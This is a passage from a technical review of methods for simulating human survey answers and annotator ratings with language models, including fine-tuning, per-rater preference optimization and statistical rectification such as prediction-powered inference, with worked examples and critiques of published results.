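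| Method | Structural agreement | Distribution distance | Correlation with each person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, one at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| LoRA, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
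| LoRA with a classification head | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Plain LoRA did worse on all three measures than a prompt that asked about one claim at a time and used no pilot data. Plain LoRA got the direction of only six of the 12 correlations right, no better than chance. It also underestimated belief in the false claims, giving an average rating of 1.57 compared with people's 2.04. With the classification head, the model got 11 of the 12 directions right and gave an average rating of 2.01.

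The two LoRA versions had the same base model and rank, so the head is the obvious explanation for the difference. But Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, and a second run of plain LoRA might have done better. They call their conclusion about the head tentative.

The advantage over prompting is also less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% intervals for structural agreement overlap, at 0.76 to 0.89 with the head and 0.71 to 0.85 for the one-claim-at-a-time prompt. The intervals for individual correlation overlap too. The fine-tuned model is clearly ahead of that prompt only on distribution distance, where the prompt with five pilot respondents comes close (0.20 to 0.26, against 0.15 to 0.22 for the fine-tuned model). A developer who cares mainly about relations between variables might do nearly as well by asking one question at a time and using the 74 people only to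 correct the estimates.

Even the best correlation with individual scores, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people in discernment.

#### The audit by subgroup

Choi and colleagues then repeated the comparison within demographic groups for the model with the classification head.

| Group | People | Structural agreement | Distribution distance | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
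| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Aged 55 to 69 | 434 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Structural agreement was much lower among conservatives. Their interval is wide, from 0.00 to 0.65, but even its upper end is below the full sample's range. One likely reason is that a random pilot of 74 people would include only about 11 conservatives.

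The distribution distance is larger in each political group than in the full sample, which means some of the model's errors cancel out when the groups are pooled. The individual correlations are also lower within every group. Some of the overall correlation of 0.37 therefore probably comes from predicting differences between groups, and the model is worse at telling apart two people in the same group.

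These results come from one survey and one sample of 74 people. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the 1,392 people used for testing, but not the variation from using a different pilot or another training run.

### A separate model for each rater

Chen and colleagues wanted to simulate particular people, including how they explain their ratings. They used two datasets, each with four raters. In the first, the raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, they scored how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5. Every rating came with a short written explanation. The first dataset had 251 to 282 training examples per rater, and the second had 300. Chen and colleagues tested the models on 100 further items from each.

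They first trained a separate LoRA correction for each rater on that rater's own examples. Then they continued with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimization, which works as follows:

1. Take an item that the target rater and another rater have both rated.
2. Treat the target rater's answer and explanation as the preferred response, and the other rater's as the rejected one.
3. Adjust the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

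The rejected response isn't wrong, since a person gave it in good faith. It is just less typical of the rater being simulated. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the logarithms of how many times more probable the preferred and rejected responses have become since this second stage began. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred response becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.626.

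For the first collection, the researchers used only pairs in which both raters had chosen the same label. For the sentences "He's a bad lot" and "He's a dishonest person", the target rater had explained that bad people can be either honest or dishonest. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote that he could also be a good person, which misses the rater's point. After the second stage, it wrote that he could be "honest or dishonest".

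The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. To measure recognizability, a larger language model picked which of the four human responses to the same item was most similar to each simulated response. Guessing would identify the intended rater 25% of the time.

| | Best prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | With preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs: correct label | 54.5% | 63.8% | 62.7% |
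| Sentence pairs: rater recognized | 28.2% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Question pairs: exact score | 41.5% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Question pairs: rater recognized | 51.0% | 51.2% | 56.0% |

The second stage made the explanations somewhat more recognizable but had almost no effect on the ratings. That isn't surprising for the sentence pairs, because the model can't learn which label a rater would choose from two responses with the same label. A developer who needs only ratings could stop after ordinary fine-tuning.

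A larger model might not need fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues gave the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 a written profile of each rater and 50 of the rater's past responses. Without fine-tuning, it predicted 65.5% of the sentence-pair labels correctly, slightly more than the small model did after training on about five times as many examples. On the question pairs, it matched fewer scores exactly (43.0%) than the small model, but its average error was smaller. Its explanations were less recognizable than those the small model wrote after preference optimization.

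The researchers also trained one LoRA correction for all four raters, with a rater identifier in the prompt. For Qwen3-4B, this predicted the sentence-pair labels about as well as the separate corrections (63.2%), but the explanations mostly lost the raters' individual character. Separate corrections need a few hundred examples from every rater, so they can't simulate someone new.

### Learning from other studies

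A developer with a small pilot can also start with a model already fine-tuned on other people's answers. Kolluri and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments in the US. The participants read or saw something, such as a news headline, and then answered yes-or-no questions or gave ratings on a numerical scale. The researchers fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

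The next table reports distribution distance with every answer scale converted to a range from 0 to 1. Individual accuracy is 100% minus the average absolute error as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Distribution distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, unfitted | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unfitted | 0.205 | 72.9% |
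| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, preference optimization | 0.181 | 74.0% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B matched the human distributions no better than a uniform guess did. Fine-tuning reduced its distance from them by 26%, and a smaller Llama model improved by 30%. Both figures compare a model with itself before training, although Choi and colleagues cite them as improvements over GPT-4o. The advantage over GPT-4o was 12% to 13%. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the noise floor at 0.125 by randomly resampling the human data, so fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap to it.

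Individual accuracy fell, for the same reason that the majority rule beat random draws in the tweet example. GPT-4o's answers cluster around the middle of the scale, which keeps the average error small. Their standard deviation was 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama model. Preference optimization, with the rejected answer taken from a person with a different demographic profile, improved both measures. Its individual accuracy was the highest in the table, but it reduced the distribution distance by 12%, less than half as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

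Data from a closely related study helped much more than data from unrelated ones. When the researchers trained the Llama model on three-quarters of the experimental conditions in each study and tested it on the rest, the distribution distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. The training targets included explanations written by another model; without them, the distance was 0.077. Both figures are below the estimated noise floor of 0.090 for this test. Even a perfect model shouldn't reliably beat a true floor, so the estimates of the floor are probably too high. When the researchers tested the model on new questions instead of new conditions, the distance fell by 49%. It seems easier for a model to learn how a new headline shifts the answers to a familiar question than to guess the answers to a new one.

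Kolluri and colleagues also varied the number of participants in the training data, and performance leveled off at about 10% of them. That is about 190 people in an average study, but the model learned from 170 studies at once, or roughly 32,000 people in total. The result therefore doesn't mean that 190 people from a single study would be enough.

### Learning the differences between groups

Huang and colleagues' method, Distribution Shift Alignment, borrows information from other groups in the same survey. Suppose a pilot includes many city dwellers but few young people from the countryside. Among city dwellers, 50% of the young and 40% of the middle-aged like sports cars. In the countryside, 20% of the middle-aged do. If age has the same proportional effect on each answer in both places, the estimate for the rural young is

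- like: 0.20 × 0.50/0.40 = 0.25
- don't like: 0.80 × 0.50/0.60 = 0.67

Rescaled to sum to 1, this gives 27% who like sports cars, without a single interview with a young person in the countryside.

The method applies this idea in two stages. The first uses ordinary fine-tuning to fit the model's predictions to the pilot's answer shares in each group. The second uses pairs of groups that differ in one background answer, such as age. It estimates the typical shift between the two groups with a quantile map, applies that shift to the prediction for the larger group, and trains the model to move its prediction for the smaller group closer to this shifted prediction. Small groups benefit most because their pilot answers are the noisiest.

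Huang and colleagues tested the method on 20 questions from each of five surveys in Europe, China and worldwide. The pilots had 1,000 to 4,000 respondents, or 4% to 41% of those available. They used the full survey results as the ground truth. The table gives average distances for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Distance from the full survey |
|---|---|
| Unfitted model | 0.808 |
| Pilot shares alone, with no model | 0.135 |
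| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 |

The second row shows the pilot's percentages, a baseline that many studies leave out. Ordinary fine-tuning was much more accurate than the unfitted model but only slightly more accurate than this baseline. It came closer to the truth than the baseline in 48% to 63% of the groups, depending on the survey, compared with 94% to 99% for Distribution Shift Alignment.

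The paper reports that the method needs 53% to 69% less real data for similar accuracy, but the average distances in the table suggest a smaller saving. Sampling error normally falls with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the average distance from 0.135 to 0.106 is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many respondents, a saving of 38%. The reported range would require error to fall more slowly than usual as the number of respondents grows. That is possible when many groups contain only a few people, but then the saving depends on how finely the researcher divides the population.

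These savings also apply only when the developer already has real answers to the question of interest. Huang and colleagues separately trained the model on some World Values Survey questions and tested it on new ones without further data. The distance was 0.058, compared with 0.073 for ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement was smaller for new populations in a group of African countries (0.067 compared with 0.076), perhaps because age or income affects opinions differently there.

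Choi and colleagues suggest trying Distribution Shift Alignment on small pilots like theirs. The method would need some adaptation, because its second stage uses only groups with at least ten respondents. Splitting 74 people by five or six background questions would leave few groups that large, if any.

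## How can real ratings correct simulated estimates?

Fine-tuning and post-hoc maps are meant to make simulated ratings more accurate. Rectification corrects only the estimates made from those ratings, and it works even when the simulator is badly biased. It also provides a confidence interval, which fine-tuning alone doesn't.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 tweets and wants to know how often people find tweets like these offensive. She picks 100 at random and pays for one human rating of each. A simulator rates all 2,000.

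| Ratings | Share "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Human, 100 tweets | 45% |
| Simulated, the same 100 tweets | 60% |
| Simulated, the other 1,900 tweets | 62% |

The best-known form of rectification is prediction-powered inference. It estimates the average as

H + λ(S_N − S_n),

where H is the human average on the n rated cases, S_n is the simulated average on the same cases, and S_N is the simulated average on N further cases. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulator can move the estimate. With λ = 1, the estimate here is 45 + (62 − 60) = 47%.

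The simulator contributes only the difference between its two averages, 62% and 60%. It rates the other 1,900 tweets as slightly more offensive than the 100, so the 100 were probably a slightly mild sample, and the estimate is raised to correct for that. If the simulator rated every tweet 10 points higher, both averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would still be 47%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the simulator's bias cancels when one simulated average is subtracted from the other, because both estimate the same population average.

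A constant bias doesn't add uncertainty to the corrected estimate. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) describes a model whose predictions are always too low by the same amount. Its squared error can be huge, but the correction removes all of it. Errors that vary from case to case also cancel on average, but they make the estimate noisier.

Simply pooling the two kinds of ratings doesn't have this property. Combining the 100 human ratings with the 1,900 simulated ones gives 61%, which is close to the simulator's own estimate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models to label text, warns that this kind of pooling reduces variance but can introduce bias.

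Applying the same formula to the share of each possible rating can correct a population's whole distribution of ratings. If λ is the same for every rating, the corrected shares still sum to 1, although a rare rating's share can fall slightly below zero. The formula can't correct the distribution of ratings for a single tweet that nobody has rated.

### The best weight for the simulator

The best λ is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Let s² be the variance of the human ratings, t² the variance of the simulated ones, and r the correlation between them across cases. The variance of the estimate is

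s²/n − 2λrst/n + λ²t²(1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the uncertainty of the human average alone. The middle term is the benefit of the simulator. If the 100 tweets are milder than usual, a good simulator also rates them lower, so its average shows some of the sampling error. The last term is the noise that the two simulated averages add.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight,

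λ = r(s/t) × N/(N + n),

and putting this back into the formula gives the smallest variance,

(s²/n)(1 − r²N/(N + n)).

The effective sample size is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a simulator. It equals n divided by the expression in the last pair of outer brackets. With n = 100 and N = 1,900, N/(N + n) is 0.95, so a correlation of 0.35 gives 100/(1 − 0.1225 × 0.95), or about 113 effective ratings. A correlation of 0.7 gives about 187. The table also shows the result of fully trusting the simulator (λ = 1), assuming its ratings vary as much as the human ones.

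| Correlation | Best λ | Effective ratings, best λ | Effective ratings, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 113 | 74 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 187 | 153 |

With λ = 1, the correction still removes the bias, but a weak simulator adds so much noise that the estimate is less precise than the 100 human ratings alone. With the best λ, a useless simulator gets no weight, so the estimate is no less precise than without it.

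In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the same 100 ratings, which reduces precision a little. Krsteski and colleagues cite work showing that this loss can outweigh the benefit when the correlation is low.

The variance formula implies that a linear post-hoc map can't improve a rectified average. The map changes the level and spread of the simulated ratings, but the level cancels, λ already adjusts for the spread, and the correlation with human ratings stays the same. Retraining the simulator helps only if it raises that correlation.

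Simulating realistic disagreement can even make an estimate less precise. Suppose a simulator predicts each tweet's probability of being called offensive, and its probabilities are well calibrated and correlate with the human ratings at 0.7. If the researcher draws one simulated rating per tweet from those probabilities, the draws look much more like human ratings, but their correlation with the actual human ratings falls to 0.7², or 0.49. The effective sample size drops from 187 to about 130. To estimate an average, she should put the probabilities themselves into the formula.

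### A random sample with known chances

The cancellation requires the 100 rated tweets to be a random sample of the population she wants to describe. If she had collected ratings only for tweets about Covid-19, she would be measuring the simulator's error on those tweets and applying it to tweets about elections, where the error might be quite different. The simulated ratings must also come from the same model and prompt in both groups. The variance formula assumes that the ratings are independent, which they aren't if a few people each supplied many of them.

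Tweets can have different chances of being sampled for human rating. Design-based supervised learning, another common form of rectification, works as long as the researcher knows each item's chance and none is zero or very close to it. *Large Language Model Hacking* notes that the method then remains valid however biased the model is.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, set out how it works. A small model first predicts each human rating from the simulated rating and other known facts about the item. Every item then gets a corrected value,

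prediction + (human rating − prediction)/π,

where π is the item's chance of being rated by a person. Items that nobody rated keep their prediction. Say a tweet has a one-in-four chance of getting a human rating, the prediction is 0.5, and the person would call it offensive, which counts as 1. Three times out of four, the tweet keeps the value 0.5. The fourth time, it gets 0.5 + 0.5/0.25 = 2.5. The average of the four values is exactly 1, the right answer, and it would still be 1 if the prediction had been 0.1 or 0.9. A value of 2.5 makes no sense as a rating of one tweet, but it is only meant to go into an average or a regression.

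### Using the pilot twice

The researcher must not use the same ratings to fit the simulator and to correct it. Suppose she had fine-tuned her simulator on the 100 human ratings and it had memorized all of them:

| Ratings | Share "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Human, 100 tweets | 45% |
| Simulated, the same 100 tweets | 45% |
| Simulated, the other 1,900 tweets | 62% |

The simulator now appears to make no errors, so there is nothing to correct. With λ = 1, the estimate is 45 + (62 − 45) = 62%, which is the simulator's own average.

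Tuning λ doesn't help, because the correlation on the 100 tweets is 1. The formula gives λ = 0.95 and an estimate of 61%, the same estimate as pooling all the ratings. The effective sample size is 2,000, so the 95% interval is about 59% to 63%. The 100 human ratings alone give an interval of roughly 35% to 55%. The researcher's estimate is therefore probably far too high, and the narrow interval makes it look very precise.

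Partial memorization causes the same problem to a lesser degree, because it makes the simulator's errors look smaller than they are and the correction is then too weak. For example, Choi and colleagues' best model of the Korean survey had already learned from all 74 people in the pilot, so data from those people couldn't also have been used to correct its estimates.

Cross-fitting avoids this problem without wasting ratings. The researcher divides the 100 ratings into, say, five groups of 20. She trains a simulator on four of the groups and measures its errors on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been left out once. She uses every rating for both training and correction, but never tests a simulator on ratings it was trained on. This requires five rounds of training instead of one.

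### A test on two surveys

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on the two US surveys described earlier. From the diet survey, they wanted to estimate average energy intake over 24 hours, which was 1,766 kilocalories. The two opinion questions, from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, were whether people's standard of living was better than their parents' at the same age and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major cases.

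They drew 100 people at random as the human sample in each case and simulated answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- A prompt gave the person's demographics.
- A prompt also gave a description of the person, which another language model had written from the person's earlier answers.
- The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers from earlier rounds of the same survey.
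- They fine-tuned it on a separate collection of 3,229 opinion questions, with the answers of 22 subpopulations.

The next table shows averages over the three questions. Error is the difference between the estimated and true average, as a percentage of the true average. The last two columns show the gain in effective sample size over using the 100 human answers alone.

| Simulator | Error, no correction | Error, λ = 1 | Error, tuned λ | Gain, λ = 1 | Gain, tuned λ |
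|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | −32% | 4.5% |
| Prompt with description | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | −36% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | −37% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | −43% | 1.6% |

(Two of the averages in the last column differ slightly from the paper's, which don't match its own figures for the three questions.)

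The paper's summary gives the error from simulation alone as 24% to 86%. The 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. It reused the previous day's answers for the diet survey and picked random answers for the other two questions. The four simulators' average errors ranged from 35% to 86%, all higher than the baseline's. The largest single error was 181%, from the model fine-tuned on opinion questions. It occurred on the diet survey and would mean people ate almost 5,000 kilocalories a day.

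Rectification with a tuned λ reduced the error to between 2.8% and 5.4%. Krsteski and colleagues describe this as below 5%, which is true of three of the four simulators. They also report a gain in effective sample size of up to 14%, but only one simulator, the prompt with a description, reached that figure, and only on one diet survey question. By the variance formula, a 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and the average gains of 1.6% to 6.9% correspond to correlations between about 0.1 and 0.3.

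These gains are too small for the simulators to explain most of the drop in error. The average λ was 0.15 on the diet survey, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly the average of the 100 human answers. Even the 14% gain narrows a confidence interval by only 6%. The paper's table doesn't include the error of the human answers alone, but a researcher who ignored the simulators would have got nearly the same results.

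With λ = 1, every simulator lost precision on every question. The worst loss, 73%, left 100 human answers worth about 27.

Party affiliation alone might have predicted answers to the Supreme Court question better than the simulators did. Its correlation with the answers was 0.51, and the formula works for any prediction, not just a language model's. Using party alone would give a gain of about 28%. The best simulator gave 2.6%, even though all the simulators had demographic and political information. The strongest single characteristics on the other two questions were gender (0.22) and income (0.23), each of which would give a gain of about 5%. The prompt with a description did much better than that on the diet survey but only slightly better on living standards. Comparing a simulator with a one-variable prediction takes almost no effort and should be routine.

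Krsteski and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so averaging many simulated answers per person would remove some of the randomness and probably raise the correlation. Stronger models might also help, since the ones they used are small or old by current standards. But even a stronger model can't make up for how little information a list of demographics contains about what someone ate yesterday.

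#### Corrections that hurt a subgroup

Correcting a population average can make the estimate for a subgroup worse. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated diet answers so that their average matched the corrected estimate, then looked at seven subgroups. The error fell in six, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The fine-tuned model was already much more accurate for women, and a correction based on everyone's average error was wrong for them.

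A researcher who needs a figure for women can apply the formula to women only. That leaves about half of the 100 human answers, so the interval would be roughly 40% wider.

### Fitting or correcting

A researcher with 1,000 human ratings has to decide how many to use for training the simulator and how many to keep for the correction. Krsteski and colleagues tested different splits on the diet survey, using 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of 1,000 answers for fine-tuning and the rest for correction (their charts also include 5%). They ran each split 100 times.

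The error was lowest with 200 answers used for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. It averaged about 1.2% with 200 or fewer answers used for fine-tuning, 1.9% with 400, and 3% with 600 or more. The gain in effective sample size rose from 0.3% to 1.2% as more answers were used for fine-tuning. Krsteski and colleagues conclude that most of the budget should go to correction, though they present this as guidance from one dataset and expect the best percentages to vary.

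For estimating a single average, their results support the stronger conclusion that averaging all 1,000 human answers, with no simulator, would have been more precise than any of the splits. The gains must be relative to the answers left over for correction, because 200 answers and such a weak simulator couldn't match the precision of 1,000 answers. A 1.2% gain on 200 answers gives the precision of about 202. Even the best split, which leaves 800 answers for correction, gives the precision of only about 802.

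Ye and colleagues derive a rule for when fine-tuning is worth its cost. If s of the n ratings go to fine-tuning, the corrected estimate beats the plain human average only if

R² > s/n,

where R² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the fine-tuned model explains. The rule assumes a very large supply of simulated ratings. Spending 20% of the ratings on fine-tuning therefore makes sense only if the model then explains more than 20% of the variance, which requires a correlation of at least 0.45. None of the simulators in the diet survey came close.

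Ye and colleagues also derived the best split and tested it on a much easier task. Their data were 90,610 wine reviews by professional critics at *Wine Enthusiast* magazine, each with a score between 80 and 100. The simulator was a small network trained on a numerical representation of the review's text, and it had to predict the critic's score. The researchers found that the variance of its errors after training on s reviews closely followed the curve

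11.06 × s^(−0.318) + 2.17.

The first part shrinks with more training and the second never goes away. Dividing the curve by the number of ratings left for correction gives the variance of the corrected average. With 10,000 ratings in total, the curve implies the following (ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the simulated average):

| For fine-tuning | For correction | Variance of the errors | Standard error of the average |
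|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 4.73 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3.40 | 0.019 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.91 | 0.024 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 2.80 | 0.037 |

The best split gives about 10% of the ratings to fine-tuning, because training on more than the first thousand or so hardly improves the model, while each rating taken from the correction still reduces precision. With only 1,000 ratings, the best share rises to about 14%, and with this curve it can never exceed 24%, however few ratings there are. Ye and colleagues tried splits from 5% to 95% and report that their rule reliably found the best one.

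On this task the combined method needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a plain average, roughly doubling the effective sample size. The result probably differs from the diet survey's because the simulators had more useful information. A critic's score is easy to predict from a review that calls the wine "one of the great Rieslings", whereas age and income are weak predictors of what someone ate for lunch yesterday. Most simulations of human raters fall in between, because the simulator is given the item but little information about the person rating it.

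Ye and colleagues trained the network to minimize the variance of its errors instead of the mean squared error, because rectification removes any constant error. This reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. When ratings were very scarce, however, prompting followed by correction did better than any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is easier to justify when the training data cost nothing, for instance because they come from an earlier survey, or when the researcher wants to use the same model for many questions.

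#### Dividing ratings between questions

When a survey has several questions, the human answers also have to be divided among them, and a simulator predicts some answers better than others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes collecting more human answers for questions on which the simulator's errors still vary more after λ is tuned. To minimize the total variance of the estimates, the number of answers for each question should be proportional to the standard deviation of those errors. With 300 answers for two questions whose error variances are 1 and 4, the best division is 100 and 200, and the total variance is 10% lower than with 150 each.

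Nobody knows the error variances before collecting answers. The paper predicts them from earlier surveys that both people and a language model answered, so a new survey doesn't need a pilot. This depends on the old questions being similar enough to the new ones.

### Choosing which items people rate

A researcher can also spend more of her budget on the items that the simulator is likely to get wrong. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, developed a method for this called confidence-driven inference:

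1. A language model labels every text, then gives a probability that its label is correct.
2. People label a first batch of texts. From these, the researchers train a small model to predict the size of the language model's error from its stated confidence.
3. Each remaining text gets a chance of human labeling proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error. The researchers update the predictions after every 50 or 100 labels.
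4. The final estimate weights each human correction by one divided by the text's chance of being chosen. If a text had a 10% chance, its correction counts ten times, standing in for the nine similar texts that nobody checked.

For an average, the estimate is the mean over all texts of

λ × model's label + (human label − λ × model's label)/π,

with the second part included only for texts that a person labeled. The weights prevent the deliberate focus on difficult texts from biasing the result.

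Gligorić and colleagues tested the method, using GPT-4o as the model, on three collections that people had already labeled: 5,480 online requests labeled as polite or impolite, 2,300 news headlines labeled by their stance on global warming, and 2,000 news texts labeled by political leaning. They estimated five quantities, such as the share of left-leaning texts and the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems. The table shows results with about 500 human labels, averaged over 100 trials. The comparison method chooses texts at random and uses λ = 1.

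| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random choice with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% |
| "We" and politeness | 319% | −8% |
| Affirming words and stance | 103% | 14% |
| Share of left-leaning texts | 30% | 21% |
| Share of right-leaning texts | 64% | 61% |

The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 ordinary human labels, at least 25% fewer for every quantity. These reductions are much larger than those in the diet and opinion surveys. GPT-4o was given the texts that people had labeled, while the survey simulators had to predict an answer from a description of the person.

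Confidence-driven inference picks texts by confidence and tunes λ, while the comparison method does neither, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the choice of texts. Tuning alone would turn the two negative gains into zero or better. A comparison with randomly chosen texts and a tuned λ would have separated the two effects. On the share of right-leaning texts, choosing and tuning together added only three percentage points.

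Gligorić and colleagues slightly overstate their method's reliability when they promise estimates at least as accurate as those from human labels alone. Tuning λ protects against bad labels from the model, but not against bad choices about which texts people should label. If the model is confident about texts that it gets wrong, those texts are unlikely to be checked, and the few that people do check get very large weights. Gligorić and colleagues themselves warn that poorly chosen sampling probabilities could make the estimate worse than one from human labels on a random sample.

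Using the model's uncorrected labels was much riskier. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of trials. Intervals based on uncorrected labels met that standard for the share of right-leaning texts, but they contained the true value in only 52% and 69% of trials for the politeness effects, 2% for the left-leaning share, and none for stance. GPT-4o agreed with people best on stance, yet its labels reversed the relationship being estimated. Headlines with words like "expert" and "proven" appeared more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern under GPT-4o's labels, but less likely under the human labels. Even when agreement is high, the remaining errors can correlate with the variable a researcher is studying.

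### Corrections with few ratings

Rectification is unbiased in theory, at least with large samples, but the correction can be very noisy when there are few human ratings. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured this on four collections of short English and German texts, including product reviews and biographies, that already had human labels. Four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also labeled the texts. In each collection, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how four characteristics of a text related to its label, and they repeated every setting 250 times.

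The researchers started at 200 human labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer. At every sample size they tested, prediction-powered inference had a smaller average error than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning had an even smaller average error, but on the collection of news texts with misinformation labels, it did worse than human labels alone at every size. The researchers looked at possible causes, including how well the models agreed with people, but couldn't explain this result.

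The limit of 200 applies to regressions with five unknown numbers and shouldn't carry over directly to a simple average. Krsteski and colleagues used between 50 and 200 human answers for their averages, and the percentage gains in effective sample size were largest with the fewest answers. One reason is that in a survey of fixed size, each additional human answer leaves one fewer person to simulate, so the N/(N + n) term in the formula falls.

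An estimate may be too imprecise to be useful even after its bias is removed. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), design-based supervised learning brought every regression coefficient to within about 0.02 of its value under hand labeling, including one that a model's labels had overestimated by 0.232. But with few hand labels, the confidence intervals were wide enough to affect whether a result was statistically significant. A researcher can check for this in advance by putting a plausible correlation into the variance formula and seeing if the interval is narrow enough to answer her question.

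## How does the fit improve with more human data?

When an estimate is too noisy, the obvious remedy is to collect more ratings. "More ratings" can mean several things, though, and they don't all improve a simulator equally:

- More items means that people rate texts nobody has rated before, so the data covers more kinds of content.
- More raters per item gives a more precise label distribution for each text.
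- More raters overall brings in new people, who may differ from the old ones.
- A larger human share means using a larger fraction of all the real ratings a study had.

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a developer could pay 20 people to rate 50 tweets each or 1,000 people to rate the same tweet. The developer would learn little from the first dataset about how much a large population disagrees on any one tweet, and nothing from the second about other tweets.

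The human share is the least informative of these quantities, because it depends on how much data the researchers happened to have. For example, 1% of the 2.9 million responses that Kolluri and colleagues collected from social science experiments is 29,000, while 20% of the 741 questionnaires used to fit LLM-RUBRIC is 148. The share also doesn't show how many people supplied the ratings. The 5% pilot in the Korean Covid-19 survey came from 74 people, and a 1% sample in the next study came from about two.

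### A frozen model plus personal deviations

Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdLLM*, describe a simulator designed to need little human data. (A journal has since published *CrowdLLM* as well.) It produces a rating in three steps:

1. A frozen language model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, rates the item without any information about the rater. The program asks it eight times and combines the answers into one reference answer.
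2. A small network takes the item and a simulated person's profile, such as gender, age, race, occupation and education. It outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the program draws that person's deviation from it.
3. A "blender" adds the deviation to the reference answer, along with some random noise.

Suppose Gemma rates a comment 2 out of 5 for offensiveness. If the network's average deviation is +0.9 for a retired teacher and −0.4 for a young student, their simulated ratings will be about 2.9 and 1.6. The prompt is the same for both, so they can share one reference answer. (The researchers set Gemma's temperature to 0, which makes it give nearly the same answer every time, so asking eight times probably adds little.)

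The small network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns the item and the profile into a distribution of deviations, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the item's description from a deviation and the profile. Training minimizes

L = L₁ + λL₂,

where L₁ penalizes poor reconstruction and unusual distributions of deviations. For numerical ratings, L₂ is the average squared difference between each real person's rating and the simulated rating for the same profile. Lin and colleagues set λ to 1. Human ratings change only the small network and the blender, never Gemma.

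If two people with the same profile rate a comment 1 and 5, the single prediction that minimizes the squared error in L₂ is 3. The simulator also averages several draws for each person (apparently ten during training), which removes most of the random variation. Much of the disagreement in a simulated crowd therefore has to come from differences between profiles. This is a problem for many tasks, since Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics usually reveal little about how a person will rate something.

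### Results with all the training data

Lin and colleagues tested the simulator on five existing datasets:

| Dataset | Humans | What they judged | Ratings | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 263 crowd workers | 1,500 texts | 13,036 | 20% of raters |
| Question difficulty | 458 crowd workers | 1,000 questions with answers | 4,576 | 20% of raters |
| Beauty products | 10,957 Amazon customers | 448 products | 11,154 | 20% of products |
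| Musical instruments | 12,396 Amazon customers | 629 products | 12,580 | 20% of products |
| Zurich vote | 180 participants | 24 projects, choosing five each | 900 | 20% of voters |

The next table gives results for the two crowdsourcing datasets. The error is the average gap between an item's simulated and real mean ratings. The distance is the average distance between the simulated and real rating distributions, in scale points.

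| Method | Offensiveness: error | Offensiveness: distance | Difficulty: error | Difficulty: distance |
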